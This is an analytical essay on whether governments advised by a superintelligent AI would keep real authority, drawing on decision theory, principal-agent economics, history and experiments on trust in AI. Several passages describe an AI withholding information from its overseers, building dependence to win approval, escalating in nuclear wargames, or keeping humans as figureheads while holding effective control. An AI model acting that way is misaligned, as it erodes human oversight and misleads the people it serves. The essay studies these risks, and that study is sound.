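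A government will usually know less about a model than its developer does. Suppose the developer's tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This would not prove that the model's advice was treacherous, since exceeding instructions is a different fault from lying. But if a developer with full access cannot establish that the model will stay within its limits, a government with less access can hardly claim to know that the chance of treachery is under 1%. The government could still use the model for decisions where a bad recommendation would do limited harm, or where people can check the answer.

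### Can the AI supply the facts and leave the values to people?

Suppose now that q is zero and the cabinet knows it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even human scientists cannot supply only the facts and leave the values to others, which is how we might like to divide the work between an AI and people. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

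The probability theorist Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Bengio's Scientist AI would work much as Jeffrey wanted. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%.

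Rudner's answer is weaker when applied to a machine than to a person, because a system that really averaged over all the theories that fit the data would have to make fewer judgements than a toxicologist does about whether the evidence is strong enough.

 

But the AI would still have to condense what it knows into something a cabinet can read. It might know of a thousand ways the vaccine could fail. If its summary leaves out every danger less likely than one in 10,000, the AI has decided for the cabinet that such dangers do not matter. The cabinet could set the cut-off itself, but a cut-off that suits a rash would be far too lax for permanent infertility. A good rule has to account for how bad each outcome would be, which is a value judgement.

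Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such judgements enter long before a scientist reaches a conclusion. In one of her examples, research on whether the industrial pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Classifying the doubtful slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as healthy could lead to deaths. In her view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not serve as evidence. By that standard, an AI could demand stronger evidence of a vaccine's safety because a mistake would kill people, but it could not call the vaccine safe because it wanted the cabinet to release it.

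### A thousand deaths or a gamble

A recommendation depends more on the advisor's values than a forecast does. Suppose a cabinet has two options. Under option S, 1,000 people will certainly die. Under option R, there is a 0.9 probability that nobody dies and a 0.1 probability that 8,000 people die. The expected number of deaths under R is 800, so an advisor that minimises expected deaths will recommend R.

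Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may choose otherwise. In standard decision theory, each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Buchak lets people differ in how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the 0.9 chance of avoiding all deaths counts as only 0.81, and R is worth −8,000 + 0.81 × 8,000 = −1,520. Option S is worth −1,000, so this person chooses S.

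| Risk function | Value of R | Value of S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | −800 | −1,000 | R |
| p to the power 1.27 | about −1,000 | −1,000 | Either |
| p² | −1,520 | −1,000 | S |
| p³ | −2,168 | −1,000 | S |

The advice "do R" therefore already contains a risk attitude, and a fairly small amount of caution is enough to reverse it.

Many decision theorists disagree with Buchak and think that r(p) should always be p. They can point out that caution leads to worse results over many decisions. If governments faced 100 independent choices like this one, 100,000 people would die if they always chose S. If they always chose R, 80,000 would die on average, and there would be about an 80% chance of fewer deaths than with S. A superintelligence that advised many governments might well see each choice as part of such a series. But a cabinet answers to the people affected by a single choice, and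 if a disaster is large enough to end the series, there are no later choices to make up for it.

Orthodox theorists can also explain a preference for S without a risk function. A cabinet might think 8,000 deaths more than ten times as bad as 1,000, perhaps because that many would overwhelm the hospitals or destroy trust in the government. The caution then enters through the values given to the outcomes. Whether or not Buchak's theory is right, someone still has to give the AI a value judgement, in this case about how much worse the larger disaster would be.

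Caution also affects whether to trust the advisor. With g = 1 and L = 99, a cabinet that weights probabilities by p² should follow the advice only if the chance of treachery is below about 0.5%, half the earlier threshold. Dorst and colleagues prove a link between trusting an expert's estimates and letting it choose, for people who maximise expected utility. A more cautious cabinet could trust all the AI's forecasts and still not want it to choose between S and R.

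The AI should show how its recommendation depends on the attitude to risk, as the table does, and the cabinet should pick the row. This is feasible for two options and one number, but a real epidemic policy would involve many more outcomes, and ministers may have no settled attitude to risk. They might then ask the AI how cautious they ought to be. That would mean relying on moral testimony, which is harder to justify than relying on a forecast.

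### The risks that present models take

If people do not specify an AI's risk attitude, they get whatever attitude its training has produced. Payne's nuclear simulation gives some idea of what that attitude might be. Each of the three models played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was accidental.

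At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused the other two cases by pushing GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

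GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. It was restrained in the four games without one and lost them all to the other models, but it won six of the eight games with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 full nuclear war. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of acting less aggressively than it threatened. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of different scenarios, so the games do not fully isolate their effect.

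These numbers don't measure what the models would advise a president, because the models were playing leaders in a game that someone had to win, one of the fictional leaders had a reputation for taking risks, and nobody would die. The study had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

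That sensitivity is a more serious problem for a cabinet than aggression alone. Ministers could learn to correct for an advisor that was always too bold by the same amount. They could not easily do so if it were cautious in ordinary times but took extreme gambles when time was short and defeat looked certain, because they would consult it most in emergencies.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that this training raises the threshold for escalation without removing the willingness to escalate. He cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the raters have partly set the model's risk attitude, though nobody asked them how a government should weigh 1,000 certain deaths against a one in ten chance of 8,000 deaths. He recommends testing models under different time pressures as well as in different scenarios. Before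 relying on a model, a government could give it the same choice between S and R with and without a deadline and see whether its recommendation changes.

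## Would the people who formally decide still hold the power?

Suppose the cabinet has tested its advisor, found good reason to trust it, and kept the right to refuse its recommendations. How much ministers would then decide depends on how often they know enough to disagree. Economists have studied the same problem in companies, where a boss can overrule subordinates who know more than she does. Aghion and Tirole (1997) show in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* how control can pass to a subordinate while the boss keeps the right to decide.

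### When the boss knows less

In their model, a principal (such as a chief executive) and an agent (such as a division manager) can carry out one of several projects that look identical at the start. Some projects would turn out very badly, so neither would pick one blindly. Both study the projects, which takes effort. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and the agent has probability e.

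A principal who has learned this chooses the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. If she has learned nothing but the agent has found his favourite, she approves it. It may not be the best project for her, but their interests overlap enough that she expects to gain from it, and she has nothing better to put in its place. The agent therefore has effective authority with probability

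(1 − E) × e

Suppose a cabinet legally makes every decision but understands 5% of the matters before it well enough to reach its own view, while its AI advisor understands 98%. The AI's proposals then settle 93% of decisions (0.95 × 0.98). The cabinet settles 5%, and in the remaining 2% neither the cabinet nor the AI knows enough to act.

The record of approvals would look even more one-sided because a well-informed cabinet would often agree with the AI anyway. Suppose the two prefer the same option nine times in ten, and the tenth time the AI's choice neither helps nor harms the cabinet. The cabinet overrules the AI only when it understands the proposal (5% of cases) and disagrees (10% of those), which is one proposal in 200. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one measure of control, but they add that subordinates don't propose what they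 know will be rejected. A veto that nobody has used for years may therefore still influence what reaches the cabinet.

The cabinet could try to learn more, but a better advisor makes this less worthwhile. Suppose a human advisor finds his preferred option half the time. A cabinet that relied on him entirely would get its own best option 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time, so studying the matter could add up to 55 percentage points. With the AI, the cabinet would get its best option 88% of the time without any study, so study could add only 12 points. If each extra bit of knowledge takes steadily more effort to acquire, a cabinet that used to master 55% of its business would now master about 12%. This can happen without the AI deceiving anyone, because ministers have limited time and sensibly spend it elsewhere.

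Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that weaken the principal further. One is having too many subordinates to give each much attention. A superintelligence that advised on every subject would be like thousands of excellent subordinates reporting to twenty ministers. Another condition is urgency. When delay would do harm, the principal checks only briefly before approving, or not at all if she trusts the agent enough. The vaccine decision would put a cabinet in this position.

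Having several superiors can weaken or strengthen supervision. Owners who share the profits equally may each leave the checking to the others, while superiors with different interests have more reason to inform themselves and may be more likely to use a veto. A coalition of rival parties might therefore watch an AI advisor more closely than a united cabinet would.

### What an uninformed cabinet can still demand

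In the basic model, an uninformed boss's formal authority is useless to her only because she would always rather accept the agent's proposal than do nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where some projects the agent might propose would leave her worse off. She can then refuse to approve any proposal until the agent proves that it isn't one of those. She doesn't need to know which project is best, but the agent must be able to give her evidence she can verify.

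A cabinet would have real power if it could demand evidence that outside scientists can check. For example, it could reject every vaccine plan until the AI had provided such evidence that the vaccine did not cause permanent infertility. The AI would still choose among the remaining plans, but the cabinet would have ruled out one danger by itself. It could do much less about a claim that a foreign leader intends something, since no document or experiment would prove it.

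*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who approve the work of AI systems. Their approval is substantive only if they can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise it risks becoming a formality, and others may blame the scientists for results they approved but could not control. The paper adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI, so a cabinet should not assume that a longer briefing would restore its control.

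An advisor with aims of its own may also prefer an ignorant cabinet. Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would share information that would help his boss study possible projects. If she learns more, she is more likely to choose her own favourite, which gives him a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his. If she learns nothing, he gets his favourite whenever he has found it, which happens with probability e. He therefore gains by sharing only if β is greater than e. An advisor with e = 0.5 would share if the boss's favourite gave him 60% of the benefit of his own. An AI with e = 0.98 would share only if it got more than 98%.

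As an advisor becomes more capable, a smaller difference between its aims and the cabinet's is enough to give it a reason to withhold information. This result applies to an AI that cares which option the cabinet chooses. Bengio's group designed the Scientist AI to have no such preference, and an aligned advisor would want the cabinet to have the information it needed.

Choosing which options to present gives an advisor influence, just as choosing which true forecast to report does. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in company decisions, argues that a system that chooses the options can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off.

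But people can also steer an advisor by choosing what it investigates. *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2015) models a carmaker whose American division runs a market study while its European division chooses the design of a new car. The Americans share their conclusion but not the underlying data, and the Europeans follow it exactly, so the outcome is the same as if the Americans had the right to decide. Yet the conclusion is an unbiased estimate of what the Europeans want, because headquarters had the Americans study European customers more closely.

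Deimen and Szalay also retell a case from the 1950s in which a manufacturer's controller asked for a second bid from consultants. He picked the second firm from a list and had his staff write a memorandum setting out criteria for comparing the bids. The staff recommended that firm and the controller accepted, remarking that it was "entirely their decision". Deimen and Szalay found no account of explicit manipulation, but the controller had chosen one of the two candidates and asked for the list of criteria.

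A cabinet that could not judge the AI's answers might therefore keep some power by choosing its questions. This works in the carmaker model because, before the study begins, nobody expects the two divisions to have systematically different tastes. It would work less well if the AI's aims consistently differed from the cabinet's, or if ministers asked the AI which questions to ask.

### When a boss does better to give up the decision

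If the cabinet usually follows the AI's advice, it might consider letting the AI decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal often does better to let a better-informed agent decide than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty about the situation.

To see why, suppose the best length for a school closure, by the cabinet's standards, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 days. The AI can work out that length, but its goals always favour a closure 10 days longer, and the cabinet knows this. If the cabinet lets the AI decide, every closure will be 10 days too long.

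Suppose instead that the cabinet asks the AI for a number but makes the decision itself. It will subtract 10 days from whatever the AI names, so the AI will add 20, so the cabinet will subtract 20, and so on until exact numbers carry no information. The AI can credibly convey only whether the right length is below or above 30 days, and the cabinet then chooses the middle of that range, 15 or 65 days. The AI has no reason to lie about this, because when the right length is exactly 30 days it wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The cabinet is wrong by 14.5 days on average, which is worse than if it had let the AI decide but better than the average error of 25 days if it had chosen 50 without advice.

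The example uses a standard model of strategic advice by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which Dessein also used. As Deimen and Szalay summarise his result, letting the informed party decide is better in that model whenever advice could convey anything meaningful. In the example, advice can do so if the AI's preference differs from the cabinet's by less than 25 days. If the difference is larger, the advice conveys nothing, and the cabinet does better by guessing than by letting the AI decide.

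Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent who knows he can be vetoed has a reason to propose what the principal will accept instead of what he believes is right, so the principal benefits less from the agent's knowledge.

This argument for a handoff is weaker than it first appears when the adviser is a superintelligence. If the AI is aligned and everyone knows it, it can report that the right length is 37 days and the cabinet can choose 37, so advice works as well as a handoff. If the AI may be treacherous, its aims may conflict extremely with the government's, and that is the exception where Dessein finds a veto worth having. The argument applies best to an AI whose aims are slightly wrong by a known amount, but a government that knew this could ask the developer to correct them.

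*Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* gives another reason to ask an expert for advice rather than let him decide, which is that this can change what he chooses to learn. An expert with the right to decide finds out what is best for himself and does it. If he has to convince someone else, she will discount advice based on what is best for him, and under some conditions this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both. The need to persuade a cabinet could similarly influence what an AI investigates.

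Aghion and Tirole's reasons for giving subordinates the right to decide hardly apply to an AI. People work harder to find good projects if nobody can overrule them, and they accept a job more readily if it lets them make choices that matter to them. An AI built to advise needs neither incentive. Their model explains why effective authority would move to the AI, but it gives the cabinet little reason to transfer the formal right to decide as well.

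### How reliance builds up

In these models the boss decides afresh each time how much to check. Oberman adds the effect of habit by letting each round of use change a person's reliance, the chance that they simply do what the AI directs:

next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + h × (1 − reliance)

Here d is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and h is the rate at which use turns the remaining independence into reliance. Reliance grows more slowly as it rises because less independence is left.

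With illustrative values of h = 0.08 and d = 0.02, a cabinet that starts with no reliance reaches 8% after one round, 33% after five and 52% after ten. Its reliance settles at h/(h + d) = 80%. If the two values were reversed, it would settle at 20%. Reliance can also fade much more slowly than it builds up. With the original values, the cabinet passes 40% in seven rounds, but if growth stops at 80%, reliance takes about 34 rounds to fall back to 40%.

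Nobody has measured h or d for a government, and Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature". Holding h constant at 0.08 is also a strong assumption, because in his analysis h depends on what the AI says. Messages that flatter users, engage them or make them dependent build reliance, but a plain, maximally helpful answer does not. If an advisor sent reliance-building messages only every other round, reliance would reach about two thirds instead of 80%.

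An AI might send these messages without any hostile aim if its training rewarded it for users' approval. In Oberman's model, users who rely on the AI question its answers less and rate them higher. In one of his examples, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 units now because it is slightly less useful, but raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. If the AI counts each round 5% less than the one before, the later gains add up to 0.19, which outweighs the initial loss. If it counts each round 10% less, they add up to only 0.09, which doesn't. A government would normally want an advisor that cares about the long term, but in this model such an advisor has more reason to build dependence.

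Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure if the advisor gave the worst possible advice. In his simplest example, this power falls linearly as reliance rises, so someone with 52% reliance can be sure of only 48% of what they could achieve alone. They may lose nothing in practice if the advice is good, but they have become more dependent on it staying good.

This is also why he objects to certifying an advisor only once. Continued use can change what was measured at deployment, so the initial check does not limit its later value. If a parliament approved an AI advisor after a trial in which ministers rejected a third of its recommendations, the trial would be weak evidence of how often they would reject its advice ten years later.

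The equation leaves out two changes that could matter more than reliance itself. People may lose the skill to decide without the AI, and ending their reliance would not then restore it. The advisor may also change what people want, so that they freely choose what it would have chosen for them. Oberman leaves this second change to future work. His equation also omits scandals, although one exposed deception could destroy a cabinet's trust overnight.

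### Rulers who kept the title

History offers several rulers who kept the right to decide for a long time while others made the decisions.

| Office | Who held effective authority | Main source of their power | What became of the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merovingian king of the Franks | Mayors of the palace | Land and armed followers | The mayor took it in 751 |
| Emperor of Japan | Regents, later shoguns | Marriage into the imperial family, later armies | It still exists |
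| British monarch | Ministers | Support in Parliament, which controls taxes | It still exists |

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what are now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the fifth century. The mayor of the palace was originally the head of the royal household. In the seventh century several kings came to the throne as children, and mayors governed on their behalf. After the mayor Pippin II defeated his main rivals in battle in 687, his family dominated the office. When the king died in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel governed for four years without appointing a new one.

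Martel's sons put Childeric III on the throne in 743. One of them, Pippin III, then asked Pope Zachary whether a king without power should keep the title. The pope replied that the man who had the power should be king, and in 751 Pippin deposed Childeric and sent him to a monastery. Power and title had been separate for more than sixty years. Taking the title earlier had been dangerous. In the 650s, a mayor from the same family tried to put his own son on the throne, and his rivals had him executed.

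The last Merovingian kings probably lost effective authority to their mayors later and less completely than the best-known account suggests. That account is by Einhard, the biographer of Pippin's son Charlemagne, and it describes a king who sat on his throne with long hair and a flowing beard and gave ambassadors the answers others had taught him. Einhard served the family that had overthrown these kings, so he had a strong reason to make them look useless. In about 710 a royal court still ruled against the mayor's own agents in a dispute over market tolls.

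In Japan, men of the Fujiwara family governed as regents from 858, at first for a child emperor and later for adults too. They married their daughters to emperors, so the next emperor was often a Fujiwara grandson. From 1086 retired emperors recovered much of this power for the imperial family, though not for the emperor on the throne. Minamoto no Yoritomo won a civil war and received the title of shogun in 1192, and military governments ruled for most of the next seven centuries. By the 1220s the shogun was a child, and another family, the Hōjō, governed for him. The emperor still had the right to appoint the shogun, and the shogun had the right to give orders, but neither decided much.

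In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba tested whether the old rights still carried any power by calling on Japan's warriors to overthrow the head of the military government. Too few joined him, and the government took the capital within weeks and exiled him to a remote island.

The imperial title nevertheless outlasted every shogun. A shogun received his title from the emperor, so abolishing the throne would have undermined his claim to rule. In 1868 samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew the last military government in the name of the emperor, who was 15. They used his formal authority to rally support and then exercised most of the power themselves.

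The British monarch still has the right to refuse assent to a bill, but no monarch has done so since Queen Anne in 1708, and even she was following her ministers' advice. Parliament had passed a bill to arm a militia in Scotland, and her ministers turned against it when they learned that a French invasion fleet was on its way there. Her predecessor, William III, had refused several bills in the 1690s. Over the century and a half after Anne's refusal, monarchs came to accept their ministers' advice as binding. In 1867, Walter Bagehot described the monarch's remaining power as the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn.

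In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium told his government that his conscience would not let him sign a law permitting abortion. The cabinet used a constitutional clause to declare him temporarily unable to reign, signed the law itself and had parliament restore him the next day. The case suggests that a government may be able to override a monarch's refusal by legal means, without a war like the one Go-Toba lost over his rights.

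An office can therefore survive for centuries after losing its power, perhaps because it has become harmless or because the people with the power find it useful. If humans still signed every order a hundred years after a superintelligence arrived, that alone would be weak evidence that they were in charge. Their formal right to decide could still be valuable, as the events of 1868 show, but only if somebody had the means to act on it. The samurai of Satsuma and Chōshū had armies, and people who wanted to recover control from a superintelligence would need a comparable source of strength.

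The British case also shows that it is not always regrettable when the formal decider loses effective authority, because there it passed from a hereditary monarch to ministers whom voters can remove. In 2019 Queen Elizabeth II accepted Boris Johnson's advice to suspend Parliament for five weeks, although she had the right to refuse. An independent court, the Supreme Court, then protected Parliament by ruling that the advice was unlawful. An AI advisor would not face elections, so people would have to make it answerable in some other way.

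We can't estimate from these cases how likely such a shift is, because historians remember the mayors of the palace for taking over, and few people remember the many stewards and chamberlains who served their masters and retired. Better information, which is how advisors gain power in Aghion and Tirole's account, also explains little of what happened. The mayors had estates and soldiers, the Fujiwara had grandsons on the throne, the shoguns had armies, and British ministers had a parliamentary majority. The kings and emperors were often children.

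### Advisors who stayed subordinate

A modern civil service comes closer to their model. Its officials know far more than a newly appointed minister and have no private army. On large questions they have still mostly followed their ministers. The British civil service helped one government nationalise coal and the railways in the 1940s and another sell off telecommunications and gas in the 1980s.

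This suggests that we can tell who has effective authority by changing the formal decider and seeing whether the decisions change. Policy changed little when a late Merovingian king died, but a British election can reverse it. For an AI advisor, the best test would be a choice that depends on values, because an honest AI should give any two governments the same factual estimates, such as how many people a vaccine will save. If a cautious government replaced a bold one and the country kept taking the same risks, voters would have reason to ask whether their government was making the decisions.

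Several things help keep officials subordinate. Ministers hear from their parties, the press, outside experts and rival departments, so they can often tell when a briefing is misleading. Parliament controls the money. Aghion and Tirole also cite the sociologist Max Weber's observation that officials do not own what they administer, though they may have substantial control over it. A permanent secretary who falls out with the government loses his office and everything that came with it, whereas a mayor of the palace could live from his estates and pay his own followers.

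Officials often do decide smaller matters. Aghion and Tirole note that a president really controls only a few of the decisions the executive branch makes. Politicians and the civil service therefore share control, with politicians choosing the direction and leaving most other decisions to officials who know more.

General staffs, the officers who plan a country's wars, have a more mixed record. During the siege of Paris in the winter of 1870–71, the Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, tried to keep the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, out of military decisions. The king listened to both men and sided with Bismarck. Moltke, the subordinate expert, lost because another strong advisor to the king disagreed with him.

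On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that France would stay out of the war and told his chief of staff, the younger Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that the army could not improvise the movement of a million men. The hope of French neutrality collapsed that evening, and the attack in the west went ahead. After the war, the general who had run the railway section argued that it could have managed the change. Whether or not the general was right, the Kaiser had no way to check Moltke's claim at the time, even though he formally commanded the army.

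By 1917 Germany's military leaders could get their way without persuading the Kaiser. Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff threatened to resign unless the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, left office, and the chancellor resigned. The Kaiser could legally have accepted the two generals' resignations instead, but they were popular heroes in the middle of a war, and he did not think he could do without them.

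Some of the restraints that have worked on officials would probably not work on a superintelligence. Ministers could still consult scientists and journalists, but those advisers would know much less than the AI and might be using it themselves. The AI would also need no salary and have no career to lose. People could keep armies, budgets and power stations out of its direct control, which would leave it closer to a civil servant than to a mayor of the palace. They could also keep the ability to replace it, but this would protect them only if they could accept the consequences of doing so.

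Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only by accepting a large loss. She then intervenes only when leaving him alone would cause a larger one. Suppose hospitals, food supplies and payments depended on the AI, and switching it off would cause 50,000 deaths. Ministers would then have reason to tolerate any policy of the AI's that caused fewer deaths than that, even if they knew it was wrong and had the right to stop it.

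## How do people behave when AI advises them?

In the economic models, a cabinet checks the AI's advice whenever checking is worth the effort. In experiments, however, people often follow a machine that has no information about the question, and in other settings they ignore a machine that is right more often than they are.

### Following a machine that knows nothing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight grey images of places for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children, and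 the robot had told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. The robot's opinions were random, so it disagreed with participants half the time whether or not they were right.

In the first experiment, 135 participants identified 72% of the targets correctly by themselves. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. They also reversed 62% of their decisions about whether to kill. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed 67% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 68% of their answers when the robot was a gesturing humanoid and 65% when it was a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

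People gave way to the robot mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 49 out of 100 in the answers they later reversed and 66 in those they kept. People who thought the robot was more intelligent gave way more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believed the robot was better at the task had good reason to switch, just as a minister should side with an advisor who is right 95% of the time.

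They were wrong to believe it, but had little chance of finding out because nobody told them which answers had been correct. If a competent robot is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about a third of the targets. About one in five runs of 12 targets will include six or more disagreements, so six in 12 would have been only weak evidence that the robot was useless. A cabinet that had received a dozen recommendations, and could not check what would have happened otherwise, would have similarly little evidence of its adviser's reliability.

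The participants weren't soldiers, and the task did not resemble real targeting. People were warier in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military. Several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and nobody who had a robot advisor mentioned following it blindly. However, what people write about their trust does not always reflect how much advice affects them.

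### Moral advice, with and without reasons

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each participant first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The advice was for or against pushing, with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor. The table gives the share of participants who then thought pushing was right.

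| Stated source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Opposite advice therefore produced a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and removing the argument had no significant effect. Participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than others rated the moral advisor's, yet ChatGPT was about as influential. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find a moral dilemma so uncomfortable that they welcome any way out of it. The experiment had no group without advice, but most people in other studies oppose pushing the stranger, so the advice in favour probably changed more minds than the advice against.

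By the time of the experiment, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on this dilemma. A government would not want its advisor to avoid taking sides on every question of value, because the government would then learn nothing about the arguments. But ministers who asked an AI how cautious to be about a vaccine might adopt its answer even if a rule required it to give reasons.

A smaller experiment suggests that reasons can make an AI more influential. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. On 12 of the dilemmas, participants heard an answer that went against common moral norms before they gave their own. Some heard it from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call, and others from a supposed AI, which was really a researcher playing recordings of a synthetic voice. On the study's scale, where a lower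 score means more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave a sentence or two of reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers.

The paper's explanation of its scoring is hard to follow, so its exact figures deserve less weight than those of Krügel and colleagues. Reasons may also matter more when people hear the same voice disagree with them a dozen times than when they read one piece of advice. In both studies, though, people took moral guidance from a machine on questions where it had no better data than they did.

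### Refusing a machine that knows more

Americans generally say they would rather get advice about medical and financial risks from a human expert than from an AI. They also revise their decisions more after hearing from a human expert, though how much more depends on the subject.

This reluctance leads to more mistakes when the AI is good. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 datasets in which people judged things such as skin lesions, faked videos and hotel reviews, with and without advice from an AI that was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Because the AI was usually right, their stubbornness lost them more correct answers than it saved.

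People yielded to a random robot but resisted a fairly good AI, most likely because they had more knowledge and evidence of their own when the AI advised them. A dermatologist has training and can look at the lesion again, whereas the participants in the drone experiment had only the memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. If so, ministers would resist an AI on subjects they think they understand, such as whether voters will tolerate closed schools, and yield to it on a new virus.

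People are more willing to accept an AI's advice if it reaches them through a human. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They built an AI to advise on investing in personal loans and showed its advice to bankers, who made the final recommendations. The bankers changed much of the advice but left its average quality about the same.

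The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. After making a first choice, each customer received advice either from the AI alone or from a banker working with the AI. The researchers told only some of the customers advised by a banker that the banker had used an AI. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's alone, especially on the riskier loans, and earned more as a result. Knowing about the banker's use of the AI made little difference, so customers probably didn't follow the joint advice because they assumed that a human and a machine together must be better than a machine. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement mainly made the advice feel more trustworthy.

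A cabinet could do for an AI what the bankers did. If ministers announced its recommendations as their own, citizens might comply more readily, even if the ministers had added nothing. This would help a vaccination campaign based on good advice, but it would also give an AI with bad aims, or whoever controlled it, a reason to keep human decision-makers in place, much as the shoguns kept the emperor.

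People also become more reluctant as the AI gets more control. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people in Britain and the United States a choice of three AI advisors. Participants rejected all three 12% of the time when they imagined consulting one about a new task, and 38% of the time when they imagined letting one act for them. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people would resist an open handoff of control more than a gradual increase in deference.

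The same participants could choose which of three advisors to ask about a dilemma. The advisors differed in whether they recommended the option that a participant's values seemed to favour and whether they argued from those values. Participants most often (40% of the time) picked the advisor that appealed to their values in support of the opposite decision. It is encouraging that people will listen to a challenge, but an advisor could use the same approach to change someone's mind.

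### Arguing with an expert persuader

A cabinet inclined to refuse may change its mind if the AI can argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in agreement with those after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

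Ordinary people recruited online shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted views by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and spending about eight hours on paid research. The AI shifted views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

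The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Their results did not improve significantly, and the AI kept a 4.1-point lead.

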